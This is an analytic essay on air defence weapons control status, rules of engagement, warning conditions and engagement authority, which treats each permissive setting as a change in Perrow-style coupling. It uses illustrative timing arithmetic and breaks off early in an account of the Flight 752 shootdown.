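# Weapons Control Status, Rules of Engagement and Autonomy Modes as Changes in Coupling

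## Coupling, time and human checks in an air defence engagement

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles, deciding which are hostile, and shooting those down before they reach their targets. The weapons include fighters, land-based missile batteries, warships and short-range guns, and they often operate in airspace shared with friendly and civilian aircraft. A crew may lose what it is defending if it waits too long to fire, but firing too readily can kill friendly pilots or airliner passengers.

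Commanders manage this with several settings. One is the weapons control status, an order that ranges from hold, which permits firing only in self-defence or on command, through tight, to free, which permits firing at anything not positively identified as friendly. Commanders also declare how likely an attack is, decide which level of command may approve a shot, and issue rules of engagement, which state when, against whom and with what limits their units may use force. On some weapons an operator can choose whether a person or the software starts the firing sequence.

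Making the weapons control status, rules of engagement or autonomy mode more permissive usually saves time. It may also remove a human check, a point at which a person must approve an engagement, or can stop it, before a weapon fires. If it does, one event in the system, such as a radar detection, leads more directly to the next, such as a missile launch. Researchers who study industrial accidents call this directness "coupling".

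### Perrow's two dimensions

The term "coupling" comes from normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where four things failed together. Operators would easily have coped with any one of these failures, but the combination misled them, and following their training made matters worse. Over half the core melted. Perrow concluded that two properties of some systems make accidents like this inevitable, however hard people try to prevent them.

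One property is interactive complexity, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes as the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways, in sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. The other is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, while a loosely coupled system can absorb a failure.

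Complexity and tight coupling don't always occur together. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand what broke and still have no way to contain the failure. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so someone can stand in for an absent dean, and people can delay or retract a bad decision. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, lists the marks of tight coupling. Nobody can delay the process, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people, and the only buffers are those that designers deliberately included, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them. Of these marks, time matters most in air defence. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for readers in health care, defines a tightly coupled process as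 one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started.

Perrow counts weapon systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues find him too pessimistic about engineering remedies. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that one failure of the US Patriot missile system was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, because specialists already understood the fault and had a software patch. Neither objection applies to his description of coupling, which is the part of his theory needed to explain the settings.

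The argument also depends on people being able to change coupling, and Perrow's own example supports this. Air traffic control became somewhat more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible. Dulac and colleagues explain that ample distance between aircraft lets someone correct a controller's mistake before it does harm.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a radar picks up something 30 km away. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017), which is US joint doctrine, classifies this as only a detection. A machine process or a human operator has to evaluate it before it becomes a track, the system's running record of one object's position, course and identity label. A person can therefore be involved from the start of the process, though software can do this step alone.

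The next step is to identify the aircraft as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The evidence may be positive, such as a transponder reply or a pilot's sighting. It may also be procedural, in which case an aircraft on an agreed route at an agreed height counts as friendly and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile. Either an operator or an automatic identification function, such as those on Aegis warships and Patriot batteries, can make the identification. The Joint Chiefs accept that automatic identification saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire and attacks on civilians.

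Two easily confused permissions follow. Commit authority lets a commander prepare an engagement, for example by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track and target, but it does not let anyone fire. Firing requires engagement authority, the power to decide that a unit will fire on a particular target. Even when the same unit holds both powers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as a separate act, which gives a person a second chance to intervene.

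The holder of engagement authority then chooses the battery or leaves the choice to a subordinate. An operator then fires, although in very crowded and fast-moving battles some systems detect and engage targets by themselves.

People can still intervene late in the sequence. An order to cease engagement stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight from intercepting, if technically possible. The Patriot at least has a radio link to its missiles. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery can send new sensor readings to a missile after launch to alter its course, until the missile's own radar tracks the target on the final approach.

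A person may be present at one of these steps and absent at another. *What to Automate* (2013), a paper on human factors, separates the type of automation (which part of the mental work the machine supports, such as sensing or deciding) from its level (how human and machine divide control). The distinction matters here because an operator who presses the firing button may be acting on a hostile label that software assigned a few seconds earlier. Requiring a person to press the button then checks very little unless the operator has some independent way to question the label.

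### Approval and veto

A person at any step may have to approve the engagement before it continues, or may only be able to veto it, in which case it goes ahead unless they object.

The Joint Chiefs base two of their three modes of control on this difference. Under centralised control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. The aim is to make the battery less likely to hit its own side. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only by exception, for example to stop fire on a friendly aircraft or to keep two batteries from shooting at the same target. This is meant to make a battery more likely to engage a hostile aircraft or missile as soon as it comes within range. In the third mode, the battery has lost all contact with higher command, and its commander takes full responsibility under the orders already in force. US doctrine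 calls this "autonomous operations", but "cut-off operation" is a clearer name because the mode has nothing to do with machine autonomy.

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer at headquarters is busy with another track, a battery that needs approval does not fire, and a hostile missile may get through. A battery subject to a veto fires even though nobody at headquarters has reviewed the shot.

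The same contrast applies between an operator and a machine. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use "supervised autonomy" for systems that perform tasks on their own while a human supervises. They worry about automation bias, the tendency of people to surrender their judgement to the system in a crisis. Scharre had made a similar point in Breaking Defense (2017) about a driver who had stopped watching his car's autopilot. With an inattentive person in the loop, he said, "you have the illusion of human judgment." *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the sweeping claim that such supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. But a check can fail in one engagement and still be worth having over a series of them. An article in Defense One (2015) recalls that after a Patriot system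 shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators had physical access and could disable it before it hit more. A malfunctioning weapon with nobody beside it might have kept firing until it ran out of ammunition.

### Slack, with numbers

Slack determines whether there is time for any of these checks. It is the time from detection to the last useful launch, minus the time the required checks take.

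Suppose the object 30 km away is a missile flying straight at the battery at 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner. (All figures here are illustrative.) It will arrive in 30,000 ÷ 250 = 120 seconds. The crew has less time than that to launch, because the interceptor needs time to fly and must destroy the missile at least 5 km out. The missile reaches that point after 100 seconds, and an interceptor averaging 500 metres per second takes 10 seconds to get there, so the last useful launch is 90 seconds after detection.

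Write *R* for the detection range, *v* for the missile's speed, *d* for the closest acceptable interception, *u* for the interceptor's speed and *C* for the total time of the checks. Then:

slack = (*R* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *C*

An operator takes 20 seconds to confirm the identity, and a headquarters takes 30 seconds to receive and answer the request. The crew then assigns an interceptor and a person fires it, which takes another 10 seconds. Together, these steps take 60 seconds, leaving 30 seconds of slack. The table shows the effect of varying the attack and of replacing the headquarters' approval with a veto, which adds no time because the battery does not wait for it.

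| Attack | Last useful launch | Slack with approval | Slack with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s, detected at 30 km | 90 s | 30 s | 60 s |
| 500 m/s, detected at 30 km | 40 s | −20 s | 10 s |
| 250 m/s, detected at 15 km | 30 s | −30 s | 0 s |

A negative number means the crew cannot complete the checks and still fire in time. The crew must skip a check, rush one, or let the missile through.

In the top row, removing the headquarters' approval doubles the slack. Whether that loosens the coupling, as more slack should, depends on when the crew fires. If the crew fires as soon as it can, the interceptor launches at 30 seconds. The headquarters saw the hostile label at 20 seconds, so it has 10 seconds to object, although it needed 30 to decide when its approval was required. If the crew waits for the last useful launch under the same setting, the headquarters has 70 seconds. But the stated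 purpose of decentralised control is to engage targets as soon as they come within range, which suggests that crews will tend to fire early.

Firing early does leave some time to stop an interceptor, if it can be stopped in flight. One launched at 30 seconds meets the missile at 60 seconds, 15 km out, so an order to hold fire has up to half a minute to take effect. The calculations also assume a single battery with one chance to engage. The Joint Chiefs prefer a layered defence with several chances, which adds a deliberate buffer in Perrow's sense, because a crew that is unsure of a target can hold its fire and leave the target to the next layer.

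Coupling depends on more than the time available. An engagement is tightly coupled when nobody has time to intervene, and also when there is time but the next event can happen without anyone's consent.

### The hypothesis

This section tests the claim that each more permissive setting removes or shortens a human check, and so tightens the coupling between detection and launch. The claim is an analyst's interpretation. The Joint Chiefs write about control, authority and the risk of friendly fire, not levels of coupling. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, already applies Perrow's ideas to weapons, with chapters on normal accidents and on the human as a fail-safe. The settings add a complication because they can move the same battery and crew from loose to tight coupling within a day.

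*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises Perrow as holding that decentralisation reduces coupling. If so, a commander who delegates engagement authority to a battery loosens the system, whereas the hypothesis predicts tighter coupling. Both can be right because they concern different links. Delegation makes the battery depend less on its headquarters, and a wrong decision at headquarters no longer reaches every launcher. But it also removes one person from the path between the battery's radar and its own launcher, which is the link the hypothesis is about.

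Coupling can also tighten without an order or a change of setting. The lower rows of the table show this for a faster missile and for a later detection. It also happens when several missiles appear at once. In one example, three of the original missiles appear together. One operator identifies them in turn, one headquarters desk answers one request at a time, and a second crew member fires. The first interceptor launches with 30 seconds to spare, the second with none, and the third 30 seconds late.

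Crews may be badly prepared when events suddenly demand tight coordination. Williams and Yampolskiy borrow the idea of "practical drift" from Scott Snook, who studied an accident in which US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters. Over long periods of routine, local practice moves away from written procedure and the system becomes more loosely coupled, so people are no longer ready when they have to coordinate tightly again.

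Commanders respond to the pressure of an attack by changing the settings. The Joint Chiefs accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks may have to settle for less certain identification, and a higher risk of friendly fire, to keep a missile from getting through. For ballistic missiles, which leave very little time, they want engagement authority at the lowest practical level. In these cases the attack tightens the coupling before anyone changes a setting, and the permissive setting is partly a response to it. Because permissive settings will tend to be in force during the heaviest raids, a simple count of accidents under each setting would mix the effect of the setting with that of the attack. Isolating the setting's effect requires comparing engagements in which the speed, range and number of the attackers are the same.

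## Weapons hold, tight and free

The weapons control status states which targets a unit may fire on. It applies to fighter aircraft and to weapons on land and at sea, including small arms. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* defines the three standard levels that US forces use. Under weapons hold, the most restrictive, units "may only fire in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority". Under weapons tight, the normal status, they "may only fire on targets identified as hostile in accordance with current ROE" (rules of engagement). Under weapons free, the least restrictive, they may fire on any target "not positively identified as friendly in accordance with current ROE".

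Whether a unit may fire therefore depends on its target's label and, because of the self-defence exception, on whether the target threatens the unit directly. In the table, "yes" means only that the status does not forbid the shot. Somebody with engagement authority still has to decide to fire, and the rules of engagement may forbid the shot for another reason.

| Label on the track | Direct threat to the unit? | Hold | Tight | Free |
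|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No | No | No | No |
| Unknown | No | Only on order | No | Yes |
| Hostile | No | Only on order | Yes | Yes |
| Friend | Yes | If a missile | If a missile | If a missile |
| Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At least for these three labels, tight and free differ only in the row for an unknown track that does not threaten the unit.

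The definitions leave two cases unclear. The first is an aircraft that US doctrine labels "neutral", which might include an airliner from a country outside the war. Weapons tight protects that airliner because nobody has identified it as hostile, but weapons free, read literally, does not, because a neutral is not a friend. Its safety then depends on the rules of engagement. The second case arises from the word "positively". An aircraft that counts as friendly only because it keeps to an agreed route has been identified procedurally, not positively, so a commander who orders weapons free should make clear whether keeping to the route is still enough.

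Hold also allows firing on an order from higher authority, an exception that tight lacks. Read literally, the definitions would let a headquarters order a shot at an unknown aircraft under hold but not under tight. This is very unlikely to be the intention. Presumably a headquarters that orders the shot has already decided that the aircraft is hostile.

### The burden of proof

Under weapons tight, a unit may fire on an aircraft only if there is evidence that the aircraft is hostile, so it may not fire on an unidentified one. Under weapons free, the unit may fire unless there is evidence that the aircraft is friendly, which makes an unidentified aircraft a permitted target.

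In an invented example, 30 friendly and ten enemy aircraft cross a battery's area. The crew correctly identifies 27 of the friendly aircraft and seven of the enemy aircraft, which leaves three of each unknown. Under weapons tight, the battery may fire only on the seven identified enemy aircraft, and the other three get past. Under weapons free, it may also fire on the six unknown aircraft, three of which are friendly.

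More generally, let *F* be the number of friends and *E* the number of enemies, and let *p* and *q* be the shares of each that remain unknown. Moving from tight to free adds *qE* enemies and *pF* friends to the permitted targets. In the example, *qE* and *pF* are both three. If the enemy sends 40 aircraft instead of ten and the shares stay the same, the move adds twelve enemies but only three friends, so the case for free gets stronger as the raid grows. But the shares will probably rise too, because a crew with more tracks to sort will leave more of them unknown, including friendly ones.

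A commander can also improve the tradeoff by keeping friendly aircraft out of an area, which brings *F* close to zero. This may be why the Joint Chiefs provide for weapons free zones around key government infrastructure while other areas remain at tight or hold. If every friendly pilot knows to stay away from a building, an unknown aircraft near it is much more likely to be an enemy.

Weapons tight helps protect friendly aircraft that remain unidentified, but not those misidentified as hostile. If the crew in the example mistakes one of its 27 identified friends for an enemy, the battery may fire on that aircraft under tight just as it may under free.

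Moving from weapons tight to weapons free changes the coupling between detection and launch because the unit no longer has to identify a target as hostile before firing. If an operator would have made that identification, the unit may now fire without waiting for the operator's judgement. If software would have made it, the change removes an automated check and may leave the human part of the engagement as it was.

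### The self-defence exception

No weapons control status takes away a unit's right to defend itself. The Joint Chiefs treat this right as inherent in all rules of engagement and all weapons control procedures. It covers threats of attack as well as direct attacks, so a crew does not have to wait for the enemy to fire first. The crew must still have grounds for thinking an attack is coming, and the rules of engagement deal with how to judge hostile intent.

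The right of self-defence may cover only the unit itself. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the special instructions for the operation. Commanders often place an air defence battery to protect an airfield or some other site. If an aircraft attacks the airfield and ignores the battery, a crew at weapons hold may have no right to fire in self-defence and must wait for an order, unless its instructions extend that right to defending the airfield.

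The exception is wider for missiles. In a note to the definitions of free and tight, the Joint Chiefs add that a unit directly threatened by a missile of any type, "friend or foe", may normally engage it. The note does not mention hold, but the definition of hold already permits self-defence. The Joint Chiefs give no reason for disregarding the missile's nationality. One possible reason is that a stray friendly missile can do as much damage as an enemy one, and shooting it down kills no pilot.

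The note covers only missiles, which is why the table has "if a missile" in the row for a threatening friend. The general right of self-defence seems to cover a mistaken attack on the unit by a friendly aircraft, since the attack is real, but the definitions do not expressly deal with this case.

With missiles, the crew's permission to fire depends on what the object is and where it is going, not on whose it is. NATO's glossary of military terms (2019) defines "recognition" as determining the nature of a detected object, possibly including its class or type. A mistake in recognition can lead a crew to apply the exception when nothing has attacked anyone. If a crew mistakes a friendly aircraft flying towards it for an incoming missile, it will believe it may fire under hold, tight and free alike, so ordering hold does not protect friendly pilots from this mistake.

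### What the label rests on

Except in self-defence, what the status allows a crew to do depends on how the aircraft has been labelled, and other people have usually set the criteria for that in advance. The area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across the joint force, draws up the identification criteria. The joint force commander approves them as part of the air defence plan, and the orders for air operations then give more specific instructions. Two forces at weapons tight can behave very differently if one accepts a "hostile" label only after a pilot has seen the aircraft and the other accepts it once the aircraft has left its permitted route.

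A correct coded reply from a transponder shows that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply does not show that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will also fail to reply. Transponders therefore protect friendly aircraft mainly under weapons free, where proof that an aircraft is friendly prevents it from being fired on. Under weapons tight, an aircraft that does not reply should remain unknown, and safe from fire, until other evidence suggests that it is hostile.

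That other evidence may come from the unit's own sensors or someone else's. Routes and heights also help, but an enemy can exploit them. An enemy aircraft following a friendly formation is on a friendly route, so a crew that relied on the route alone could let it through. The Joint Chiefs describe fighter patrols that inspect returning strike aircraft to make sure no enemy is following them home.

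An object's behaviour on radar is most useful for identifying it when nothing friendly behaves the same way. Cruise and ballistic missiles have distinctive flight profiles and leave little time to respond, so the Joint Chiefs want the rules of engagement normally to let crews engage them on detection. Small, slow drones, by contrast, are difficult to detect and track, and may look much like the small drones that friendly troops fly. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, a manual for ground forces under air attack, lists decoys, ground clutter and the need to tell military threats from other aircraft among the problems these forces face. A drone may therefore remain unknown until it reaches its target. Under tight, troops may not fire on it unless it threatens them, while under free they could shoot down one of their own drones.

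Even a sound identification may not reach every unit. The Joint Chiefs caution that participants may not all see the same identification data, because their data links and displays differ. If one battery's screen shows a track as hostile and its neighbour's shows it as unknown, only the first battery may fire under weapons tight. The Joint Chiefs advise planners to consider using fewer kinds of label, to reduce confusion and the risk of friendly fire.

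They also advise units to take every opportunity, within the time available, to resolve doubts about identity before firing, with no exception for weapons free. A crew at free may fire on an unknown aircraft, but it should still try to identify the aircraft first if it has time.

### One unknown aircraft under each status

The battery from the earlier calculation now faces an aircraft instead of a missile. The aircraft has the same speed, course and detection range, so the last useful launch again comes 90 seconds after detection. The operator sends a transponder challenge, gets no reply, and after 20 seconds labels the aircraft unknown. The crew still needs 10 seconds to assign and fire an interceptor. The battery holds engagement authority unless the status requires an order.

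Under weapons free, the crew may launch at 30 seconds, when the aircraft is 22.5 km away. The interceptor reaches it half a minute later. The crew may wait, but the status does not require it to learn anything more before firing.

Under weapons tight, the crew may not fire until it has evidence that the aircraft is hostile. It needs the last 10 seconds to launch, so it must find that evidence by 80 seconds. That gives the crew a further minute to check the route, ask headquarters or look for a report from another sensor. If the aircraft is still unknown at 80 seconds, the crew must let it continue unless it becomes a direct threat.

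Under weapons hold, the crew needs an order to fire even on an aircraft labelled hostile, and the headquarters again takes 30 seconds to give one. The crew must therefore send its request by 50 seconds, when the aircraft is still 17.5 km away. This leaves it 30 seconds to gather evidence before asking, half as long as under weapons tight, although the headquarters may use its own 30 seconds to look for more.

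If the aircraft fires a missile at the battery 60 seconds after detection, all three statuses permit the crew to defend itself, so the statuses have the same effect while the attack lasts.

Suppose instead that the aircraft is a friendly fighter returning home with a failed transponder. Under free, the battery may launch 30 seconds after detecting the fighter, and the pilot may not know that anything is wrong. The fighter's route and height could still save it if the identification criteria count them as proof that it is friendly. A controller who has been following the flight could also save it by passing its identity to the battery in time. Under tight, the missing reply alone should not be enough to classify the fighter as hostile, and the extra minute leaves more time to identify it by its route and height or through a controller.

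But tight protects the pilot only while the aircraft is labelled unknown. Battle damage that has knocked out the transponder may also have forced the pilot off the agreed route to take a shorter way home. If the criteria treat a silent aircraft off its route as hostile, the crew will change the label, and tight will then permit the shot. The same hit caused both the silence and the change of route, so they are not independent evidence that the aircraft is hostile. Hold would still protect the pilot, because the crew would need an order to fire, but the headquarters may be looking at the same hostile label.

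### Other wordings and newer editions

In the US forces, the joint definitions take precedence over the manuals of the individual services if they conflict, unless the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has issued more current guidance. The services still apply the same terms in different conditions. A status holds within a defined volume of airspace, and for a group of warships the missile engagement zone usually moves with the ship it protects, such as an aircraft carrier. The zone may therefore move over a friendly aircraft that has stayed where it was. On land, the status also governs soldiers with rifles and machine guns, who may have to identify targets by eye alone.

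American units in a multinational force follow alliance doctrine that the United States has ratified, so NATO's wording can matter to them. NATO has its own list of brevity codes, the short words crews use on the radio. ALSSA, the centre that writes manuals shared by the US services, cautions in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) that the American list differs from NATO's.

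Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* summarises NATO definitions that differ slightly from the American ones. Weapons free is the same in both. For weapons tight, the NATO definition requires a target "confirmed as hostile", while the US definition uses "identified" instead of "confirmed", which may or may not mean that NATO requires stronger evidence. At weapons hold, NATO units may fire when they are under attack or have a formal order, whereas the American right of self-defence also covers a threatened attack. Wikipedia is a weak source for the wording of military orders, but if its summary is accurate, an American crew at hold could lawfully fire on an aircraft that was about to attack, while an allied crew beside it would have to wait unless other rules gave it the same right.

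The American wording may have changed since 2017. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a new edition of the joint publication dated 6 April 2023. The changes the Air Force adopted from it are small, such as "achieving" for "attaining" in the definition of combat identification, and none concerns weapons control status. That is only faint evidence that the three definitions survived, because the summary covers the Air Force's own manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, shows that readers need a military access card to open the current joint publications online. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which gives more practical detail, also requires a login, and its publisher put it through a worldwide review in October 2025. An outsider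 therefore cannot confirm that crews still use the 2017 definitions word for word.

### Who sets the status, and for what

The area air defence commander sets the weapons control status for the joint force and may delegate this authority to subordinate commanders, including the regional and sector commanders, who are each responsible for part of the defended area. Delegation can extend down to the tactical level. Each status applies to a particular area and time.

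The Joint Chiefs allow different weapons and different areas of airspace to have different statuses at the same time. The status for ballistic missiles may also differ from the one for "air-breathing" threats, meaning aircraft and cruise missiles, whose engines need air. Some batteries can engage both, so a single crew may be at weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft. This is sensible because few friendly objects follow the path of a ballistic missile and waiting for further proof could use up the time available to engage, whereas friendly aircraft may be all around.

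Under this arrangement, a target's type matters as much as its identity. The crew has to recognise an object as an aircraft before weapons tight can protect it. If the system classifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew will apply the permissive status to it, even though no commander has relaxed the rules for aircraft.

A commander can confine the risk by splitting the airspace. Fighters may have one zone and ground-based missiles another, and the missiles could be at hold wherever the fighters patrol. In a joint engagement zone, fighters and missiles work in the same airspace. The Joint Chiefs consider this appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in their picture of the battle and can keep the missiles from targeting friendly fighters. They still accept some risk to friendly aircraft there if low-flying cruise missiles require the use of every available weapon.

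Three areas, two kinds of weapon and two classes of target can produce twelve entries, each set to hold, tight or free. Where areas overlap, the crew also has to know which order prevails. A commander who moves one entry from tight to free changes the burden of proof only for the shots that entry covers. A battery cut off from its headquarters may keep applying a status that headquarters meant to last only a few minutes.

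## Air defence warnings and the level of command that may authorise fire

Two more settings apply to the crew that receives the weapons control status. The air defence warning condition indicates how likely an attack is, and the level of engagement authority determines whether the crew or a higher command decides on each shot. A higher warning condition does not by itself authorise anyone to fire, but it often leads commanders to delegate that decision to lower levels.

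### White, yellow and red

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define three air defence warning conditions. White means an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow means it is probable, and red means it is imminent or in progress. The area air defence commander sets a baseline condition for the whole joint force, and the command network passes it to every fire unit. The condition for ballistic missiles may differ from the one for aircraft and cruise missiles, so a battery can be at red for one and white for the other.

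The US Army's *Establish Air Attack Warning System*, an undated training text, defines air defence warnings by which aircraft are present or approaching. Red means hostile aircraft are inside the area, or close by and very likely to enter. Yellow means hostile or unknown aircraft are on their way. Under this definition, one unidentified aircraft could be enough for yellow, so a friendly pilot whose transponder has failed might trigger the warning that makes crews more suspicious of him.

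All three conditions describe an area, not an individual track. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile at white and one in 20 at red, with many airliners still flying. An operator notices something suspicious about a track that is ten times as common among hostile tracks as among others. The odds that the track is hostile are 10 to 999 at white, a probability of about 1%, and 10 to 19 at red, about 34%. The operator is right to be far more suspicious at red, but the track is still probably harmless, and it would be a mistake to assume it is hostile because an attack is imminent.

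Regional and sector commanders may declare a higher condition than the baseline for their own areas, but not a lower one. The US Army text likewise allows any commander to raise the condition but not lower it. In effect, a battery works under the highest condition that any commander above it has declared.

Some arithmetic suggests the reason for this rule. Suppose three commanders stand above a battery. Each overlooks one real attack in five, and each wrongly declares red on one quiet night in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook the same attack only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, but at least one declares a false red on 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of quiet nights. In practice they share sensors and will make many of the same mistakes, so both effects will be weaker, but the rule still leads to fewer missed attacks and more false alarms. That tradeoff is good if a false alarm just means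 the crews lose some sleep, but much worse if red also makes them quicker to fire.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that crews and equipment cannot stay at high alert indefinitely, and want part of the force to rest or do maintenance unless it is fighting or moving. A sector commander who thinks the baseline is too high cannot lower it to let the crews rest.

### From a warning to a posture

A change of condition "should not automatically prescribe a specific action", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They list seven things for commanders to consider instead:

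- the readiness of weapons, usually expressed as how many can launch and how soon
- the alert posture of the force
- the weapons control status
- the engagement criteria
- the positions of batteries, fighter patrols and valuable support aircraft
- whether to launch the aircraft waiting on alert, or bring them to a higher state of readiness
- ways to make the force harder to target, such as decoys and limits on radar and radio transmissions

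Only the weapons control status and the engagement criteria directly affect which targets a crew may fire on. Other settings change the time available. Crews already at their consoles can launch sooner, which adds slack, while a battery that switches off its radar to hide may detect an attacker later, which reduces it.

Standing procedures can turn these considerations into a fixed response. Under the same joint doctrine, planners of ground-based defences should "establish conditions for automatic permissions" to keep the defence responsive, and a warning could be one of those conditions. The US Army text is stricter about local air defence warnings, which cover one part of the battlefield instead of the whole theatre. Units that receive these warnings must react in specific ways, which their commanders must write into the units' standing procedures beforehand.

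The Army's reason is that many of its units have no air defence battery to protect them, and a supply company has no time to debate its options once aircraft are on their way. The prepared reaction may be harmless, such as scattering the trucks and taking cover, but it could also put the company's machine-gunners at weapons free whenever a red warning arrives.

Such a procedure would also change who can relax the weapons control status. Subordinates can do so only with delegated authority, but any sector commander may raise the warning. If a red warning also sets the status to weapons free, a sector commander with no authority over the status can relax it by declaring red. A person still makes a decision, but it is about how likely an attack is, and that person may not be thinking about friendly aircraft at all.

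### Who decides on the shot

Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defence commander. From there it can pass to a region, a sector, a battalion's fire direction centre or a single fire unit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow different levels for aeroplanes, helicopters, drones and missiles, and the levels may change during an operation. In their example, the lowest-level short-range units decide whether to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries decide whether to engage ballistic missiles. The decision to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector or higher.

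The time available explains much of this pattern. The table applies the earlier slack formula to four attackers. It again allows 20 seconds to identify the target, 30 for a headquarters to approve and 10 to fire. These and the other figures are invented. The interceptor must hit the aircraft and the cruise missile at least 5 km out, the drone 500 metres out and the ballistic missile 15 km out. It averages 1,000 metres per second against the ballistic missile and 500 against the others.

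| Attacker | Last useful launch | Slack if headquarters must approve | Slack if the fire unit decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 250 m/s, detected at 100 km | 370 s | 310 s | 340 s |
| Low cruise missile, 250 m/s, detected at 15 km | 30 s | −30 s | 0 s |
| Drone, 50 m/s, detected at 3 km | 49 s | −11 s | 19 s |
| Ballistic missile, 1,500 m/s, detected at 100 km | 42 s | −18 s | 12 s |

The crew has time to ask headquarters only about the aircraft. The drone is the slowest of the four, but the crew detects it too late to ask. Mistakenly firing on a drone or missile also tends to do less harm, because neither carries a pilot.

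Like the weapons control status, the arrangement fails if the crew misidentifies the type of target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, a crew that mistook an airliner for a cruise missile might not have to ask the sector before firing.

American guidance is not entirely consistent about how far down to delegate the authority to fire. The US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory paper, recommends the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and the air defence plan allow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use nearly the same phrase for ballistic missiles, but for air and missile defence in general they want a control centre to keep engagement authority as long as it can manage the battle adequately. The two approaches differ most in a light raid, when both the sector and the unit below it could manage the battle.

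Authority to defend a base against small drones often goes to the individual services. In the US Air Force's example, a base commander may use the base's weapons inside a base defence zone. The zone extends only as far as those short-range weapons can shoot and has its own entry, exit and identification procedures. The base commander can therefore authorise fire without asking the sector, but only in a small, published area of airspace that friendly pilots know how to enter safely or avoid.

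When one element temporarily transfers engagement authority to another, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want both elements and their subordinates to acknowledge the transfer. Otherwise two headquarters might both believe they hold the authority, or each might wait for the other to decide.

### When headquarters does not answer

The level of authority determines who decides to fire, while the mode of control determines how a battery and its headquarters interact over a particular track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make centralised control the normal mode against aircraft. Under decentralised control, a battery no longer has to wait for approval, but it has no wider choice of targets because the rules of engagement and the weapons control status still apply.

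A battery under centralised control may not fire without approval from headquarters, except in self-defence. If its communications fail completely, however, it enters cut-off operation and its commander may decide alone whether to fire. The crew therefore has to distinguish an unanswered request from a lost connection. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, cut-off operation begins only when voice, data link and text chat have all failed. A crew that has had no reply on one channel still needs approval, and should try the others. But the definition sets no time after which silence counts as lost contact, and a crew under attack might not be able to tell whether headquarters is busy or the network has failed.

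A cut-off unit's authority to fire depends on the last orders it received. At weapons hold it may fire only in self-defence, because no order to fire can reach it. At weapons tight or weapons free, losing contact does not change which targets it may fire on, but it no longer has to ask anyone before firing.

Earlier directives can narrow these permissions, for example by requiring a unit to go to weapons hold if it loses contact. A unit that has lost contact stops receiving news of friendly flights, so its commander knows less about them just when he has to decide alone. A human commander can at least recognise that an old order no longer fits the situation, which an automated weapon might not.

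### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran, the operator of the missile launcher had asked his superiors about the target and received no answer.

The two main accounts appeared in 2021, and both governments had a stake in the findings. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, part of the state's own aviation authority, issued its final report in March and left most of the military's conduct out of its inquiry. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) followed in June. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Its forensic team of public servants examined the Iranian report and used classified intelligence, but had no access to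 the witnesses or the crash site.

At about 02:00 that morning, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied troops, in retaliation for the US drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterstrike, Iran put its air defences on their highest level of alert and moved mobile launchers around Tehran into position. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard Corps' aerospace force, later said the defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times, and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". The Iranian board said the high alert began immediately after the missile launch, but World of Aviation, describing an earlier Iranian report, said the alert level was raised at about 04:00.

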